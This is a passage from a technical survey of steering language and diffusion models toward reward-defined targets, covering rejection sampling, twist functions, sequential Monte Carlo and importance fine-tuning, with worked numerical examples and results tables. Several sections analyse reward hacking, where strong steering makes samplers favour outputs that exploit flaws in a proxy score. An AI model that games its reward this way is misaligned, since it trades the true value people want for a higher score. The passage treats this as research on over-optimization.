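The term −log a measures wasted draws, and KL(p‖q′) measures how far the returned texts are from the target. Both are non-negative, so reducing KL(p‖q) limits both. Suppose the target is split equally between two kinds of text, A and B, and the proposal draws A 45 percent of the time, B 5 percent, and a failing text otherwise. KL(p‖q) is then 1.20, of which 0.69 comes from rejecting half the draws and 0.51 from the imbalance between A and B. The returned texts all pass, but 90 percent are A.

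Importance weights would correct that imbalance, but GUARD omits them. Kim and colleagues did test Independent Metropolis–Hastings, which converges to the exact target by repeatedly proposing a new text and either accepting it in place of the current one or rejecting it. It converged very slowly, and each move took at least as much computation as a full run of their rejection sampler. Omitting the weights is reasonable for a service that has to return one text per request, but someone estimating how often different kinds of text occur would need them.

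DPG is hard to start when the base model rarely passes, because almost every early draw has weight zero. Kim and colleagues therefore first prompt the model for the desired property and train on the resulting draws. They tested this on texts that must contain particular strings and on stories that open negatively and must end positively. The learned proposal passed far more often than the base model, and the accepted texts stayed close to the target. Prompting alone gave less varied texts than DPG.

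GUARD guarantees only that the output passes the test. When the request is for a particular string, passing the test is the same as meeting the true objective. But whether an ending is positive is a matter of judgement, so if a classifier is used as the test, GUARD guarantees only that the classifier labels the ending positive.

### Twist functions and sequential Monte Carlo

In the dragon example, the sampler went wrong at the first word because it had no estimate of how each opening would turn out. Chan and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2, an early language model, when they looked for names that fit both "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying the two sets of next-token probabilities at each step gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan", because bland opening words suit both prompts. Multiplying the probabilities of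 whole completions instead gave a ranking that had a correlation of 0.96 with GPT-2's own ranking for "My favorite physicist and author is", compared with 0.09 for the token-by-token version.

Zhao and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, use learned twist functions to supply the missing estimate. Write φ(x) for the factor by which the target multiplies the base probability of a finished text, which is exp(r(x)/β) for a tilted target and 1 or 0 for a threshold target. The ideal twist for an unfinished text s is the average of φ over the base model's continuations:

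ψ*(s) = Σ p0(continuation | s) · φ(s + continuation).

ψ* is 0.1 for the dragon opening and 1 for the kitten opening. Multiplying each next-token probability by the twist of the resulting text gives 0.05 for dragons and 0.5 for kittens, and rescaling these gives dragons the correct 9 percent. With ideal twists at every step, this procedure samples the target exactly. Zhao and colleagues call the distribution it samples from the twist-induced proposal. A network that outputs twist values for all possible next tokens at once makes the proposal practical to compute.

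For a tilted target, the ideal twist is the average of exp(r/β), which differs from exponentiating the average score. For example, with β = 1, an opening that leads to a score of 0 or 4 with equal chance has a twist of 27.8, while one that always leads to 2.5 has a twist of only 12.2, despite its higher average score. So steering toward a tilted target favours openings that occasionally score very well.

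Computing the ideal twist would mean summing over every continuation, so a network has to approximate it. Let p_t be the target's distribution over the first t tokens, and π_t the distribution that the current twist ψ_t implies, proportional to p0·ψ_t. Contrastive twist learning minimises the sum of KL(p_t‖π_t) over all positions t. Its gradient (the direction that increases the loss has the opposite sign) is

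E_{p_t}[∇log ψ_t] − E_{π_t}[∇log ψ_t].

The first term raises the twist on beginnings of texts from the target, and the second lowers it on beginnings drawn from the distribution defined by the current twists. The terms cancel when the two distributions agree. Texts from the target are scarce, so Zhao and colleagues approximate the first term with draws weighted by φ on the finished text. The second term uses only the learned twists, so training compares estimates for unfinished texts with scores for finished ones. Zhao and colleagues chose the mass-covering direction so that early mistakes are less likely to eliminate beginnings that would have ended well.

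Sequential Monte Carlo applies importance weights while the text is still growing. The sampler keeps K partial texts and extends each by one token from a proposal q. It then gives each text the weight

w_t = [p0(token | text) / q(token | text)] · [ψ_t / ψ_{t−1}].

Next it draws K texts from this set with replacement, in proportion to their weights, which copies promising beginnings and drops unpromising ones. Suppose the proposal is the base model, the twists are ideal, and there are five partial stories about dragons and five about kittens. Each dragon story would have weight 0.1 and each kitten story weight 1, so about one dragon story would remain after resampling. At the last token, φ replaces ψ_t, so errors in earlier twists cancel on average. Some implementations resample only when the effective sample size falls too low. Because resampling makes copies with the same opening, the K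 finished texts may come from only a few beginnings.

### Bounding the distance to the target

The effective sample size can be high even when the samples miss half the target distribution, so Zhao and colleagues developed a stricter test. Their sampler gives an unbiased estimate of the normalising constant Z, but the logarithm of that estimate is too low on average, because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The average log estimate is therefore a lower bound on log Z, and the bound is tight when the sampler is close to its target.

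The upper bound requires one exact draw from the target. The procedure places this draw among the K texts, keeps at least one copy of it through every resampling step, and computes the same estimate. The logarithm of the estimate is now too high on average. The difference between the two bounds is at least the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between the target and the distribution of a single text returned by the sampler. A small difference therefore guarantees that the sampler is accurate.

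The earlier example, in which the proposal reproduces A faithfully but gives B a probability of one in a million, illustrates the gain. A thousand draws contain only A, all with weight Z/2, so the lower estimate is log Z − 0.69 and looks stable. If an exact sample replaces one of those draws, half the time it will be a B with weight 500,000·Z, and the estimate will jump to about log Z + 6.2. Otherwise it will be another A and the estimate will not change, so a cautious user would repeat the test with several exact samples.

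Exact samples are hardest to get for the targets where the test would be most useful. Rejection sampling is slow but feasible for a target that the base model hits once in 100,000 draws. In the 2024 paper, Zhao and colleagues had no exact samples for their most strongly steered toxic-story target and could show only an example of the output.

### What the experiments found

The toxic-story experiment with a threshold, in which a learned proposal saved many draws, also tested resampling. Weighted draws from the base model usually included no story that met the threshold. Adding resampling with learned twists produced stories that did, given enough partial texts. With the twist-induced proposal, resampling no longer made a noticeable difference, so most of the benefit in this task came from a good proposal.

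Zhao and colleagues then used their bounds to compare training methods on three tasks. The first used toxic stories again, this time weighted by the classifier's probability of toxicity. The second was to generate one-star product reviews. The third, infilling, was to write 15 tokens between a fixed prompt and a fixed 10-token continuation. Each cell gives KL(q‖p) followed by KL(p‖q), and lower is better.

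| Training method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.4 / 14.1 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 |
| Contrastive twists | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 |

On toxic stories, PPO did best on KL(q‖p) and contrastive twists did best on KL(p‖q), in each case the direction that the method's own training minimises. The differences have little practical effect, since by the sample-size rule a KL(p‖q) of 1.32 requires some multiple of four draws and one of 1.07 some multiple of three. The differences are much larger for infilling, because few texts fit a given continuation. The same rule gives roughly 130 draws for DPG and over a million for PPO, but it takes the exponential of a KL averaged over 2,000 different continuations, which magnifies any error in that average.

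The infilling result doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence's direction, because the methods also trained on different samples. DPG and contrastive learning used exact target samples, which are easy to get in this task because the base model can generate 25 tokens after the prompt and the last ten can be treated as the fixed continuation. PPO used only its own samples. Zhao and colleagues recommend DPG when exact samples are available and contrastive twists otherwise.

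These results showed that learned twists can bring a sampler close to its target, and provided a way to measure how close. The models, a 33-million-parameter story-generation model and GPT-2 Medium, were tiny by current standards, and the outputs were short. For the toxic stories and the reviews, a classifier defines the target, so the divergences in the table measure sampling error relative to the classifier's target. No human readers checked whether the stories were toxic.

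### How accurate the look-ahead must be

Small errors at each step could accumulate over a long text, so learned twists might help only with short ones. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, work out how accurate the twists have to be. An ideal twist's value for an unfinished text equals the average of its values after one more step by the base model. Zhu and Lu measure a learned twist's departure from this by its Bellman error, which is ε if the two quantities are always within a factor of 1 + ε of each other. They also assume that a single step never changes the twist's value by more than a factor of L.

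Under these assumptions, sequential Monte Carlo with the base model as proposal gets within a distance δ of the target if the number of partial texts is at least

L⁶ · T · (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ),

where T is the number of steps and δ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outputs. When ε is at most of order 1/T, the factor (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) stays below a constant however long the text is. The total running time is then of order L⁶T²/δ, which is polynomial in T.

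They also prove that any method that can only sample next steps from the base model and query the twist will, in some cases, need time that grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2T/3). In these cases, the high-scoring texts lie along one of exponentially many paths, and the twist gives too little indication of which branch to follow. Over 1,000 steps, (1 + ε)^(2T/3) is about 2 when ε is 0.001 and more than 10²⁷ when ε is 0.1. Without any limit on the Bellman error, the base of the exponential is L instead of 1 + ε.

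The method may still need a lot of computation in practice, since L⁶ is a million when L is 10. The condition on ε also has to hold for every possible unfinished text, which nobody can verify for a trained network. The limit on L rules out twists that drop to zero, so the theorem doesn't directly cover strict pass-or-fail tests like those of Kim and colleagues. Steps can be whole sentences instead of tokens, which allows an ε of about 0.02 for a text of 50 sentences. But one sentence will probably change the twist more than one token does, which would increase L.

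Many systems skip the weights and follow a single path, picking each step in proportion to the base probability times the twist. Zhu and Lu bound the error of this method by 2tε after t steps, so guaranteeing an error below 1 percent over 1,000 steps would require ε below 0.000005. The dragon example proves that the method can fail, which an upper bound alone doesn't. If the twist for the dragon opening is 0.5 instead of 0.1 and later twists are accurate, the method produces dragon stories a third of the time instead of 9 percent. Running it a million times doesn't reduce this excess. Sequential Monte Carlo would give each dragon story a fifth of a kitten story's weight, which would return the share to 9 percent.

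A Metropolis–Hastings step can also correct a single path afterwards. Zhu and Lu's version generates a complete new text, compares its weight with that of the current text, and replaces the current text with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two weights. Halving the permitted error δ doubles the bound on computation for sequential Monte Carlo, whereas the number of Metropolis–Hastings repetitions grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. This theorem assumes a small Bellman error and a finite L. Neither was guaranteed in the experiments where Kim and colleagues observed very slow convergence for a similar method, so their results don't contradict it.

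The "approximate reward models" in the title are approximate only for unfinished texts. Zhu and Lu motivate their question by noting that learned reward models deviate from the true objective, but their proofs define the target by φ and set the twist of a finished text equal to φ. The theorem therefore covers look-ahead error but not score error. Even a completely wrong score can have ideal twists with zero Bellman error. In the earlier example, human readers agreed with only 40 percent of the classifier's toxic labels. Ideal twists for that classifier would make sampling efficient, but 60 percent of the stories would still be false alarms.

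### Adaptive sampling on internal activations

*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, October 2025) presents AISP, a method that does come with a claim about score error. AISP learns a new proposal for each prompt without changing the model's parameters. At every position, it adds random noise to the pre-logits, the vector that a language model computes just before its output layer turns it into token probabilities. It then always picks the most likely token, so each noise pattern determines one response.

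Each round of AISP resembles a round of the cross-entropy method. AISP draws 32 noise patterns from a normal distribution, generates a response with each, scores the responses with a reward model, and moves the mean of the distribution to the weighted average of the patterns. After 32 rounds it returns the highest-scoring of all 1,024 responses, as in best-of-n, rather than a sample from a tilted target distribution. With a single round and extremely strong steering, AISP reduces to best-of-n over noisy responses.

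Moving the mean to the weighted average minimises KL(p‖q) among normal distributions with fixed spread. This kind of mass-covering training can work poorly when the proposal is too simple. For example, if two separate clusters of noise patterns give good responses, the best-fitting mean lies between them, where responses may be poor. Kanai and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency suffers when the target is far from normal.

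They state that a penalty for moving away from the unperturbed pre-logits mitigates reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in the reward model. The penalty enters the weights as a correction for the difference between the current and original noise distributions, the counterpart of the ratio p0(x)/q(x) in CbAS. They multiply this correction by 1 − α for numerical stability. They tuned α to maximise reward on ten prompts and selected values between 0.999 and 0.99999, which leave at most a thousandth of the correction in place, so the version they tested has almost no penalty.

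Their measurements of distance from the base model support this reading. In one tuned setting, the estimated KL divergence was 90.6. They give no figure for best-of-n, but the bound analysed by Beirami and colleagues implies a divergence of at most 5.9 for best-of-1,024. The comparison is rough because the AISP estimate covers the model with the learned shift but not the final selection. A setting with weaker steering reached the same average reward at a divergence of 19.3, so a large part of the extra distance did not raise even the reward model's score.

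Kanai and colleagues do provide some evidence that does not depend on the reward model. GPT-4 preferred AISP's responses to those of best-of-n in nine of twelve combinations of model, reward model and dataset, with two ties and one narrow loss. The share of problems solved rose from 34.1 to 41.4 percent on HumanEval, which tests programming, and from 66.0 to 67.5 percent on GSM8K, which tests school mathematics. These results suggest that the search did not badly over-optimise the reward in the settings tested, but they don't show that the penalty was responsible. Testing that would require varying the penalty's strength and scoring the responses by something other than the reward model. Kanai and colleagues did vary the strength, but for those runs they report only reward and distance from the base model.

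## Learning proposals for diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. During training, each clean image x_0 is mixed with random noise, x_t = α_t·x_0 + σ_t·noise, at every level from almost no noise to almost pure noise, and a network learns to predict the clean image from the noisy one. The sampler starts from pure noise and typically takes 50 to 200 steps. At each step, it predicts the clean image, moves part of the way toward it, and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. Diffusion models for text or proteins do something similar with discrete symbols. Reward models are designed to score finished images, though, so a sampler that favours promising images at step 20 has to estimate their final scores while they are still mostly noise.

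### Scoring the predicted image

The sampler needs the ideal twist from the previous section, which here is the average of exp(r(x_0)/β) over the finished images that the base model could still reach from x_t. The usual shortcut approximates this average with only one call to the reward model. The network already predicts a clean image at every step, so the sampler scores that prediction and exponentiates the result.

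The shortcut is biased because a network trained to minimise squared error predicts the mean of all the clean images consistent with x_t. Early in generation, those images differ so much that their mean is blurry. For example, suppose two noisy images have the same prospects as the earlier text openings. The first leads to a score of 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the second always leads to 2.5, so at β = 1 their ideal twists are 27.8 and 12.2. If the blurred prediction for the first image scores 2, the shortcut gives 7.4 and 12.2, which reverses the order. The blurred prediction might not score 2, because a reward model trained on sharp images won't necessarily give a blend of two images the average of their scores. Both errors shrink as the noise decreases and the possible finished images become more alike.

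Sequential Monte Carlo cancels such errors on average if it computes the last weight from the finished image. But image samplers often run only four to eight particles (the partial outputs they generate in parallel), and they can't recover a particle that they eliminate at step 20 because of a bad guess. One response is to score only finished outputs and fine-tune the model on them, and another is to learn a better look-ahead.

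### Fine-tuning on accepted images

Denker, Padhy and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Importance Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, score only finished images. One round of their method goes as follows:

1. Generate a batch of images with the current model and record every step.
2. Accept each image with a probability that grows with its importance weight.
3. Train the model on the accepted images with the ordinary denoising objective.

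The weight is p0·exp(r/β)/q, as for any tilted target, but a diffusion model's probability of an image is hard to compute because it sums over every path from noise to that image. Denker and colleagues instead compute the ratio p0/q for the path the sampler followed. At each step, the base model and the fine-tuned model draw the next image from normal distributions with the same spread but different means. If the means are Δ standard deviations apart and the random draw is ε, the step adds −Δ²/2 − Δ·ε to the logarithm of the ratio. With Δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, that is −0.225. The sampler keeps a running total, so the weights add almost no computation. A similar substitution reduced the effective sample size in CbAS, but here the path ratio equals the image ratio exactly if the fine-tuned model has fitted its accepted images perfectly.

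Weights over long paths tend to be very uneven, so the method clips them. The acceptance probability is min(1, w/c), with c chosen to accept a fixed share of the batch. If four images have weights 0.5, 5, 50 and 5,000, and c is 50, their acceptance probabilities are 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 1. Without clipping, the last image would account for 99 percent of the total weight. Clipping slows the approach to the tilted target but doesn't change the endpoint, because all the weights are equal once the model matches the target. Denker and colleagues prove that KL(q‖target) never rises from one round to the next if every fit is exact. This doesn't prove that the rounds reach the target, and large models don't fit exactly.

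The main experiment fine-tunes Stable Diffusion v1.5, a text-to-image model, separately for each of three prompts. The proxy is ImageReward, a network trained to predict which images people prefer. Each of 25 rounds generates 128 images and accepts about a tenth of them. The comparison includes FK-Steering, which resamples base-model particles during generation, and two other fine-tuning methods: DPOK, which uses reinforcement learning, and adjoint matching, which needs the reward model's gradients. Each cell gives the average ImageReward followed by diversity, which measures how much the images for one prompt differ.

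| Method | Green rabbit | Two roses | Two dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.21 / 0.154 | 1.13 / 0.108 | 0.52 / 0.193 |
| Best-of-6 | 1.33 / 0.149 | 1.62 / 0.121 | 0.97 / 0.161 |
| FK-Steering, 6 particles | 1.21 / 0.147 | 1.65 / 0.108 | 0.99 / 0.139 |
| DPOK | 1.62 / 0.065 | 1.59 / 0.106 | 1.01 / 0.144 |
| Adjoint matching | 1.71 / 0.050 | 1.50 / 0.088 | 1.33 / 0.132 |
| Importance fine-tuning | 1.46 / 0.051 | 1.53 / 0.077 | 1.01 / 0.120 |

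Importance fine-tuning raises the reward well above the base model's, but best-of-6 achieves about the same reward with far more variety. The practical advantage of fine-tuning is speed. After about seven hours of training on a single graphics card, the model generates one image per request, while best-of-6 generates six. Denker and colleagues describe the fine-tuned model's diversity as comparable to that of two other fine-tuning methods, DPOK and relative trajectory balance, but it is lower than both on all three prompts.

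The low diversity is hard to interpret because a steep tilted target is itself less varied than the base model. The images may reflect the target faithfully, or training may have lost part of it. The set-up also departs from the theory by adding a penalty for moving away from the base model and training from a buffer of only 64 images, and no final weighting corrects the result. Denker and colleagues used no second measure of quality, but they noticed that fine-tuned images could look oversaturated at Stable Diffusion's default guidance setting, which controls how closely an image follows its prompt, and they turned this setting down for the evaluation.

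A smaller experiment varied the strength of the tilt, which increases as β falls. The model generated handwritten digits, and the score was the log-probability that a classifier gave to the digit 2. The researchers also computed FID, a distance between generated and real images that was not used for steering. At β = 100, only 8 percent of the images passed as a 2. At β = 0.5, 98.3 percent did, and the FID was 85, its best value. Lowering β to 0.01 raised the share only to 99.0 percent but increased the FID to 150, which means the images were much further from real digits. The FID uses the same classifier's internal features, so it is only a partly independent check.

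### One large tilt as many small ones

Pachebat, Conforti and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning*, also score only finished outputs, but without importance weights. They split exp(r/β) into N equal factors exp(r/(Nβ)) and fine-tune the model once for each factor. Each small tilt needs only a simple correction to the denoising direction, the direction in which the network moves a noisy image (diffusion papers call it the score, which has nothing to do with the proxy score):

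new direction = old direction + (1/(Nβ)) · Cov(direction toward x_0, r(x_0)).

The covariance is taken over the clean outputs that could have produced the noisy one. If the higher-scoring clean outputs lie mostly to the left, the covariance points left.

The tilt has to be small, as a two-point example shows. Suppose the clean output is equally likely to be −1 with score 0 or +1 with score 1. The covariance of position and score is then 0.5. A tilt of strength 0.1 should move the average position from 0 to 0.04996, and the formula gives 0.05. A single tilt of strength 5 should move it to 0.987, but the formula gives 2.5, far beyond either point. Applying fifty tilts of 0.1 and recomputing the covariance each time avoids most of that error. For each tilt, the method draws a fresh dataset from the previous network and trains a copy of that network toward the corrected direction, estimating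 the covariance roughly from one clean output at a time.

The iterative tilting update does not compare the current network with the base model, p0. Each network learns from the previous one's samples and directions, so an error in one tilt carries over to the next. The N tilts together produce the intended target only if each is accurate. The path weights of Denker and colleagues contain p0 in every round, so they can correct the model when it drifts.

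The only test is on points in a plane. The base distribution has two round clusters centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and the score is four times the vertical coordinate, so the exact tilted target has the same clusters two units higher. Pachebat and colleagues compare runs with 20, 50, 100 and 200 tilts and include no other method. They conclude that all four recover the target. Their table gives a negative log-likelihood between 6.3 and 7.2 and a squared error in the mean between 1.6 and 2.2. From the known formulas, a perfect model would have a negative log-likelihood of about 2.8 and no error in the mean, while a model that still sampled from the base distribution would have about 6.8 and a squared error of 2 per coordinate. A perfect model would also get these worse figures if it were mistakenly compared with the base distribution, so the table doesn't settle whether the method worked.

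The example couldn't have tested the central approximation, because with a linear score and clusters of this shape, the covariance formula is exact for a tilt of any size. Splitting the tilt therefore gains nothing, which may be why more tilts brought no steady improvement. A learned reward model on images would be a much harder test.

### Learned twists for images

*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to steer a fixed base model. For images, this network shifts the random noise in each denoising step. The method, TRI-TSMC, learns the shift in rounds of weighted maximum likelihood, with an importance weight for each whole path.

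Before the refit, the method raises each weight to a power τ between 0 and 1. With τ = 0.1, a weight 1,000 times as large as another counts only twice as much. The method chooses τ to keep the reweighted batch within a set KL divergence of the current proposal, which is the trust region in its name. If every refit were exact, the proposals would pass through less tilted versions of the target without overshooting it. With τ = 0.5 in each round, the first three rounds would reach 50, 75 and 87.5 percent of the full tilt.

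The published pseudocode seems to depart from this scheme. Resampling already copies the paths with high weights, but the pseudocode collects the paths after this step and applies the weights again. This double weighting would fit the proposal to a steeper tilt than intended. With enough particles, the weights in the next sampling run would correct for this, but the image experiments use four.

In those experiments, Wang and colleagues steer Stable Diffusion v1.5 and the larger SDXL toward high ImageReward. For each prompt, the method generates four images, refits once and generates four more. During generation, it scores the predicted clean image at five points and weights each particle by the change in score since the previous point. These changes sum to the final score, so biased early guesses cancel out of the total weight. With β set to 0.05, one extra point of ImageReward multiplies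 an image's odds by about 485 million. Eight paths can hardly represent such a steep target, so in practice the procedure works more like a search for high ImageReward.

The experiments include two measures not used for steering. HPS is another model of human preferences, and GenEval measures the share of images that contain what the prompt specifies. Each cell lists the result for Stable Diffusion v1.5, then SDXL.

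| Method | ImageReward (used for steering) | HPS | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.233 / 0.752 | 0.246 / 0.282 | 0.428 / 0.551 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.750 / 1.094 | 0.267 / 0.296 | 0.599 / 0.732 |
| Best-of-8 | 0.945 / 1.195 | 0.276 / 0.301 | 0.670 / 0.811 |
| FK-Steering, 8 particles | 0.930 / 1.238 | 0.270 / 0.298 | 0.630 / 0.723 |
| TRI-TSMC | 0.979 / 1.275 | 0.270 / 0.300 | 0.601 / 0.660 |

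TRI-TSMC has the highest ImageReward for both models, and its held-out scores are well above the base model's. But compared with best-of-8, it gains only 0.03 and 0.08 points of ImageReward, while GenEval falls by 7 and 15 percentage points. Wang and colleagues describe the secondary scores as comparable to the baselines', which is reasonable for HPS but overstates the GenEval result on SDXL. Some of the gap may arise because they report the best ImageReward and HPS among each method's K images, and K is four for TRI-TSMC and eight for best-of-8. Compared with best-of-4, GenEval is level for the smaller model and 7 points lower for SDXL. Matching the number of paths also doesn't account for the compute used to train the network, which takes 200 updates per prompt.

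### Learned twists for masked sequences

Discrete diffusion models replace noise with masking. Training masks some symbols in a text or protein, and the network learns to predict them. Generation starts with every position masked and reveals a few at a time. Symbols have no meaningful average, so a sampler can't score a mean prediction. It usually draws several completions of a partly masked sequence, scores each one, and averages exp(r/β). Scoring more completions gives a better estimate but takes longer.

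This estimate can be biased early on too. If the sampler fills all the hidden positions at once from the network's separate predictions, it ignores how the positions depend on each other. For example, if the network gives equal probability to "New York" and "Los Angeles", half of the guesses will be "New Angeles" or "Los York". The score then reflects sequences that step-by-step generation would seldom produce.

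*Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to output the twist directly. Its method, CDM, uses the same objective as Zhao and colleagues' contrastive twist learning. The target examples come from sequential Monte Carlo with the slow estimate, and the contrasting examples are samples from the base model, weighted by the learned twists.

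Tilting changes how likely each finished sequence is but does not change the masking process, so masking a finished sequence from the target gives a correct partial example at any masking level. This saves compute because one sequence, which takes a lot of compute to generate, can be reused for many updates. The twist network is a small addition to the base model's last layer and increases the compute per step by about 5 percent or less.

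The alternative is to draw partial sequences from the base model and fit the twist to estimated values by regression. Such draws rarely include the high-scoring sequences that matter most later. In the toxic-text task, CDM reached higher rewards in the same training time, which Kim, Yoon and colleagues attribute to the contrastive examples. They also acknowledge that if high scores are very rare, the sequential Monte Carlo run that supplies the target examples may represent the target poorly, and the twist will then fail to learn the parts of the target that the run missed.

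They tested CDM on four tasks, each with a second score that took no part in the steering:

| Task | Steering score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic text | a toxicity classifier | a classifier trained on multilingual data |
| Regulatory DNA | a model of gene-switch activity | the same type of model, trained on separate data |
| Proteins | distance between the generated structure and a folding model's prediction | another distance measure for the same two structures |
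| Replies from LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model | a preference model | a different preference model |

Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared CDM with best-of-n, sequential Monte Carlo with the slow estimate, the regression twist and, where the reward allowed it, a version that used reward gradients. They plot the scores against computing time. CDM did better in nearly every comparison, on both steering and held-out scores. The exception was DNA, where sequential Monte Carlo with four guesses per estimate matched CDM on the steering score but had a worse held-out score. Two samplers can therefore reach the same proxy score even though their outputs differ in quality by another measure.

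These are better checks than the image experiments offer, but the paired scores have a lot in common. The two protein measures rely on the same folding prediction, so a protein whose structure is mispredicted can score well on both. The two DNA models share an architecture and were trained on the same experimental dataset. A held-out score of this kind can reveal a sampler that exploits one model's quirks, but not an error that both models make.

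### Does sampling the target avoid over-optimization?

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same tilted target as these methods, as the first section showed. Sampling can therefore avoid only the further damage that imperfect training does, which weakens the argument that sampling from the target avoids over-optimization because the target still contains the base model's probabilities.

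Kim, Yoon and colleagues provide evidence that such damage occurs. They compared CDM, with the base model as its proposal, against two methods that fine-tune a diffusion model on the reward: d1, which uses reinforcement learning, and DRAKES, which passes reward gradients back through generation. At comparable toxicity scores, the fine-tuned models produced less varied text, which was also less fluent according to GPT2-XL, a separate language model. For proteins, d1 again lost diversity while CDM kept it. The reward measured neither diversity nor fluency, so these differences count in favour of sampling.

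Wang and colleagues steered a masked diffusion model toward low perplexity, meaning text to which another language model assigns high probability. FK-Steering with 48 particles reached a low perplexity of 10.2, measured with Qwen2.5-1.5B, but some of the selected texts consisted of broken word pieces and strings of repeated years. FK-Steering samples toward a tilted target and draws every path from the base model, but neither feature prevented this. A steep tilt can outweigh a low base probability, and theirs was steep enough that halving the perplexity multiplied a text's weight by about 1,000.

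TRI-TSMC's sample texts were much more readable, which might suggest that a learned proposal solves the problem. But its reward also included a grammar classifier. When Wang and colleagues gave FK-Steering a similar mixed reward, most of the difference disappeared. With GPT-2 as the judge of fluency, the results were:

| Method | Perplexity (lower is better) | Grammar score | Share of distinct words |
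|---|---|---|---|
| FK-Steering, fluency only | 36.7 | 0.393 | 0.520 |
| FK-Steering, fluency and grammar | 31.1 | 0.710 | 0.525 |
| TRI-TSMC, fluency and grammar | 29.8 | 0.727 | 0.488 |

Changing the reward had a much larger effect than learning the proposal. With Qwen2.5 as the judge, TRI-TSMC had lower perplexity than FK-Steering with the mixed reward (9.9 against 11.7), but FK-Steering had a better grammar score and more varied wording. The grammar score isn't held out for either method that uses it, so variety is the only independent measure in this comparison. TRI-TSMC scored worse on variety with both judges.

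The GPT-2 runs also differ from the image runs in how they use early score estimates. At each of ten checks, TRI-TSMC weights a particle by the larger of its last two estimated scores. Unlike changes in score, these values don't add up to the final score, and Wang and colleagues describe no final weight that would correct for this. As described, the method makes the early estimates part of the target, so using more particles would reproduce the errors in those estimates more exactly.

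None of these image experiments steers by a safety score such as an unsafe-image classifier. Both text-to-image studies use ImageReward. The only safety-related proxy is the toxicity classifier of Kim, Yoon and colleagues, who steer toward toxic text. A second classifier also rates their outputs as toxic, but this doesn't show how many unsafe outputs a classifier would miss if a designer used it to steer away from them.

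## How score errors reach the outputs

Importance weights and twist functions bring a sampler closer to its target distribution. Because that target is defined using the proxy score, it includes the score's errors, so sampling from it more accurately can make the outputs worse.

### A perfect sampler with a flawed score

Suppose a base model writes three kinds of reply. Exploits are replies that score highly only because of a flaw in the score.

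| Kind of reply | Base probability | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.099 | 2 | 2 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 6 | −5 |

The score is exactly right for 999 replies in 1,000, and its correlation with the true value under the base model is 0.84. Most designers would be glad to have such a proxy. Sampling the tilted target exactly gives these results:

| Distribution | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Mean proxy score | Mean true value |
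|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.193 |
| β = 2 | 75.7% | 22.6% | 1.7% | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| β = 1 | 44.2% | 35.9% | 19.8% | 1.91 | −0.27 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.5% | 3.2% | 96.3% | 5.84 | −4.75 |

At β = 1, for example, the unnormalised weights are 0.900 for ordinary replies, 0.099 × 7.39 = 0.73 for good ones and 0.001 × 403 = 0.40 for exploits, so exploits make up 19.8 percent of the total. Mild steering helps because the base model produces 99 good replies for every exploit. As β falls and steering strengthens, the mean true value peaks at about 0.38 near β = 1.75, returns to the base model's level near β = 1.2 and keeps falling, while the mean proxy score rises throughout. This over-optimization occurs even though the example has no sampling error or look-ahead error.

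Now suppose the designer aims for the β = 0.5 target with a weak sampler, which draws 100 replies from the base model and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β). A batch of 100 contains an exploit only 9.5 percent of the time. In the other batches, about ten good replies outweigh ninety ordinary ones, and the sampler returns a good reply roughly 85 percent of the time. The returned replies have a mean true value of about 1.1, compared with −4.75 for the target, only because the sampler draws too few replies to find exploits reliably.

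Better sampling removes the protection. The KL divergence from this target to the base model is 6.55, so by Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule the sampler needs some multiple of 700 draws. With 10,000 base draws, it would return an exploit about 96 percent of the time, which matches the target distribution. A proposal that draws all three kinds of output equally often reaches the same rate with only 100 draws. Its effective sample size is about 36, compared with about 14 for a typical batch of 100 base draws, so a designer who looked only at effective sample size would prefer the sampler that returns exploits.

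### When conditioning on a proxy helps

The effect of a threshold target on the true value, v, has an exact formula. If pass(x) is 1 for outputs that reach the threshold and 0 for the rest, and p is the base model's probability of passing, then

mean v among passing outputs − mean v under the base model = Cov(v, pass) / p,

with the covariance taken under the base model. Conditioning on the proxy therefore helps exactly when passing and true value are positively correlated. In the example, a threshold of 2 keeps good replies and exploits. The correlation is 0.93, and the mean true value rises to 1.93. A threshold of 6 keeps only exploits, the correlation is −0.27, and the mean falls to −5.

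For a tilted target, exp(r/β) replaces pass(x) and Z replaces p. The correlation between exp(r/β) and the true value is 0.43 at β = 2, −0.12 at β = 1 and −0.26 at β = 0.5. The correlation between r itself and the true value is 0.84, which guarantees only that a sufficiently slight tilt will help. Strong steering toward a score can therefore lower the average true value even when the score meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy.

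Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves a related result for policies that take several actions in a row, such as a language model choosing tokens. Success conditioning means collecting trajectories, keeping the successful ones and imitating their actions. Proposition 7.1 compares doing this with a proxy for success and doing it with success itself. In any given state,

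gain from the proxy / gain from true success = √(I_proxy / I_true) × correlation.

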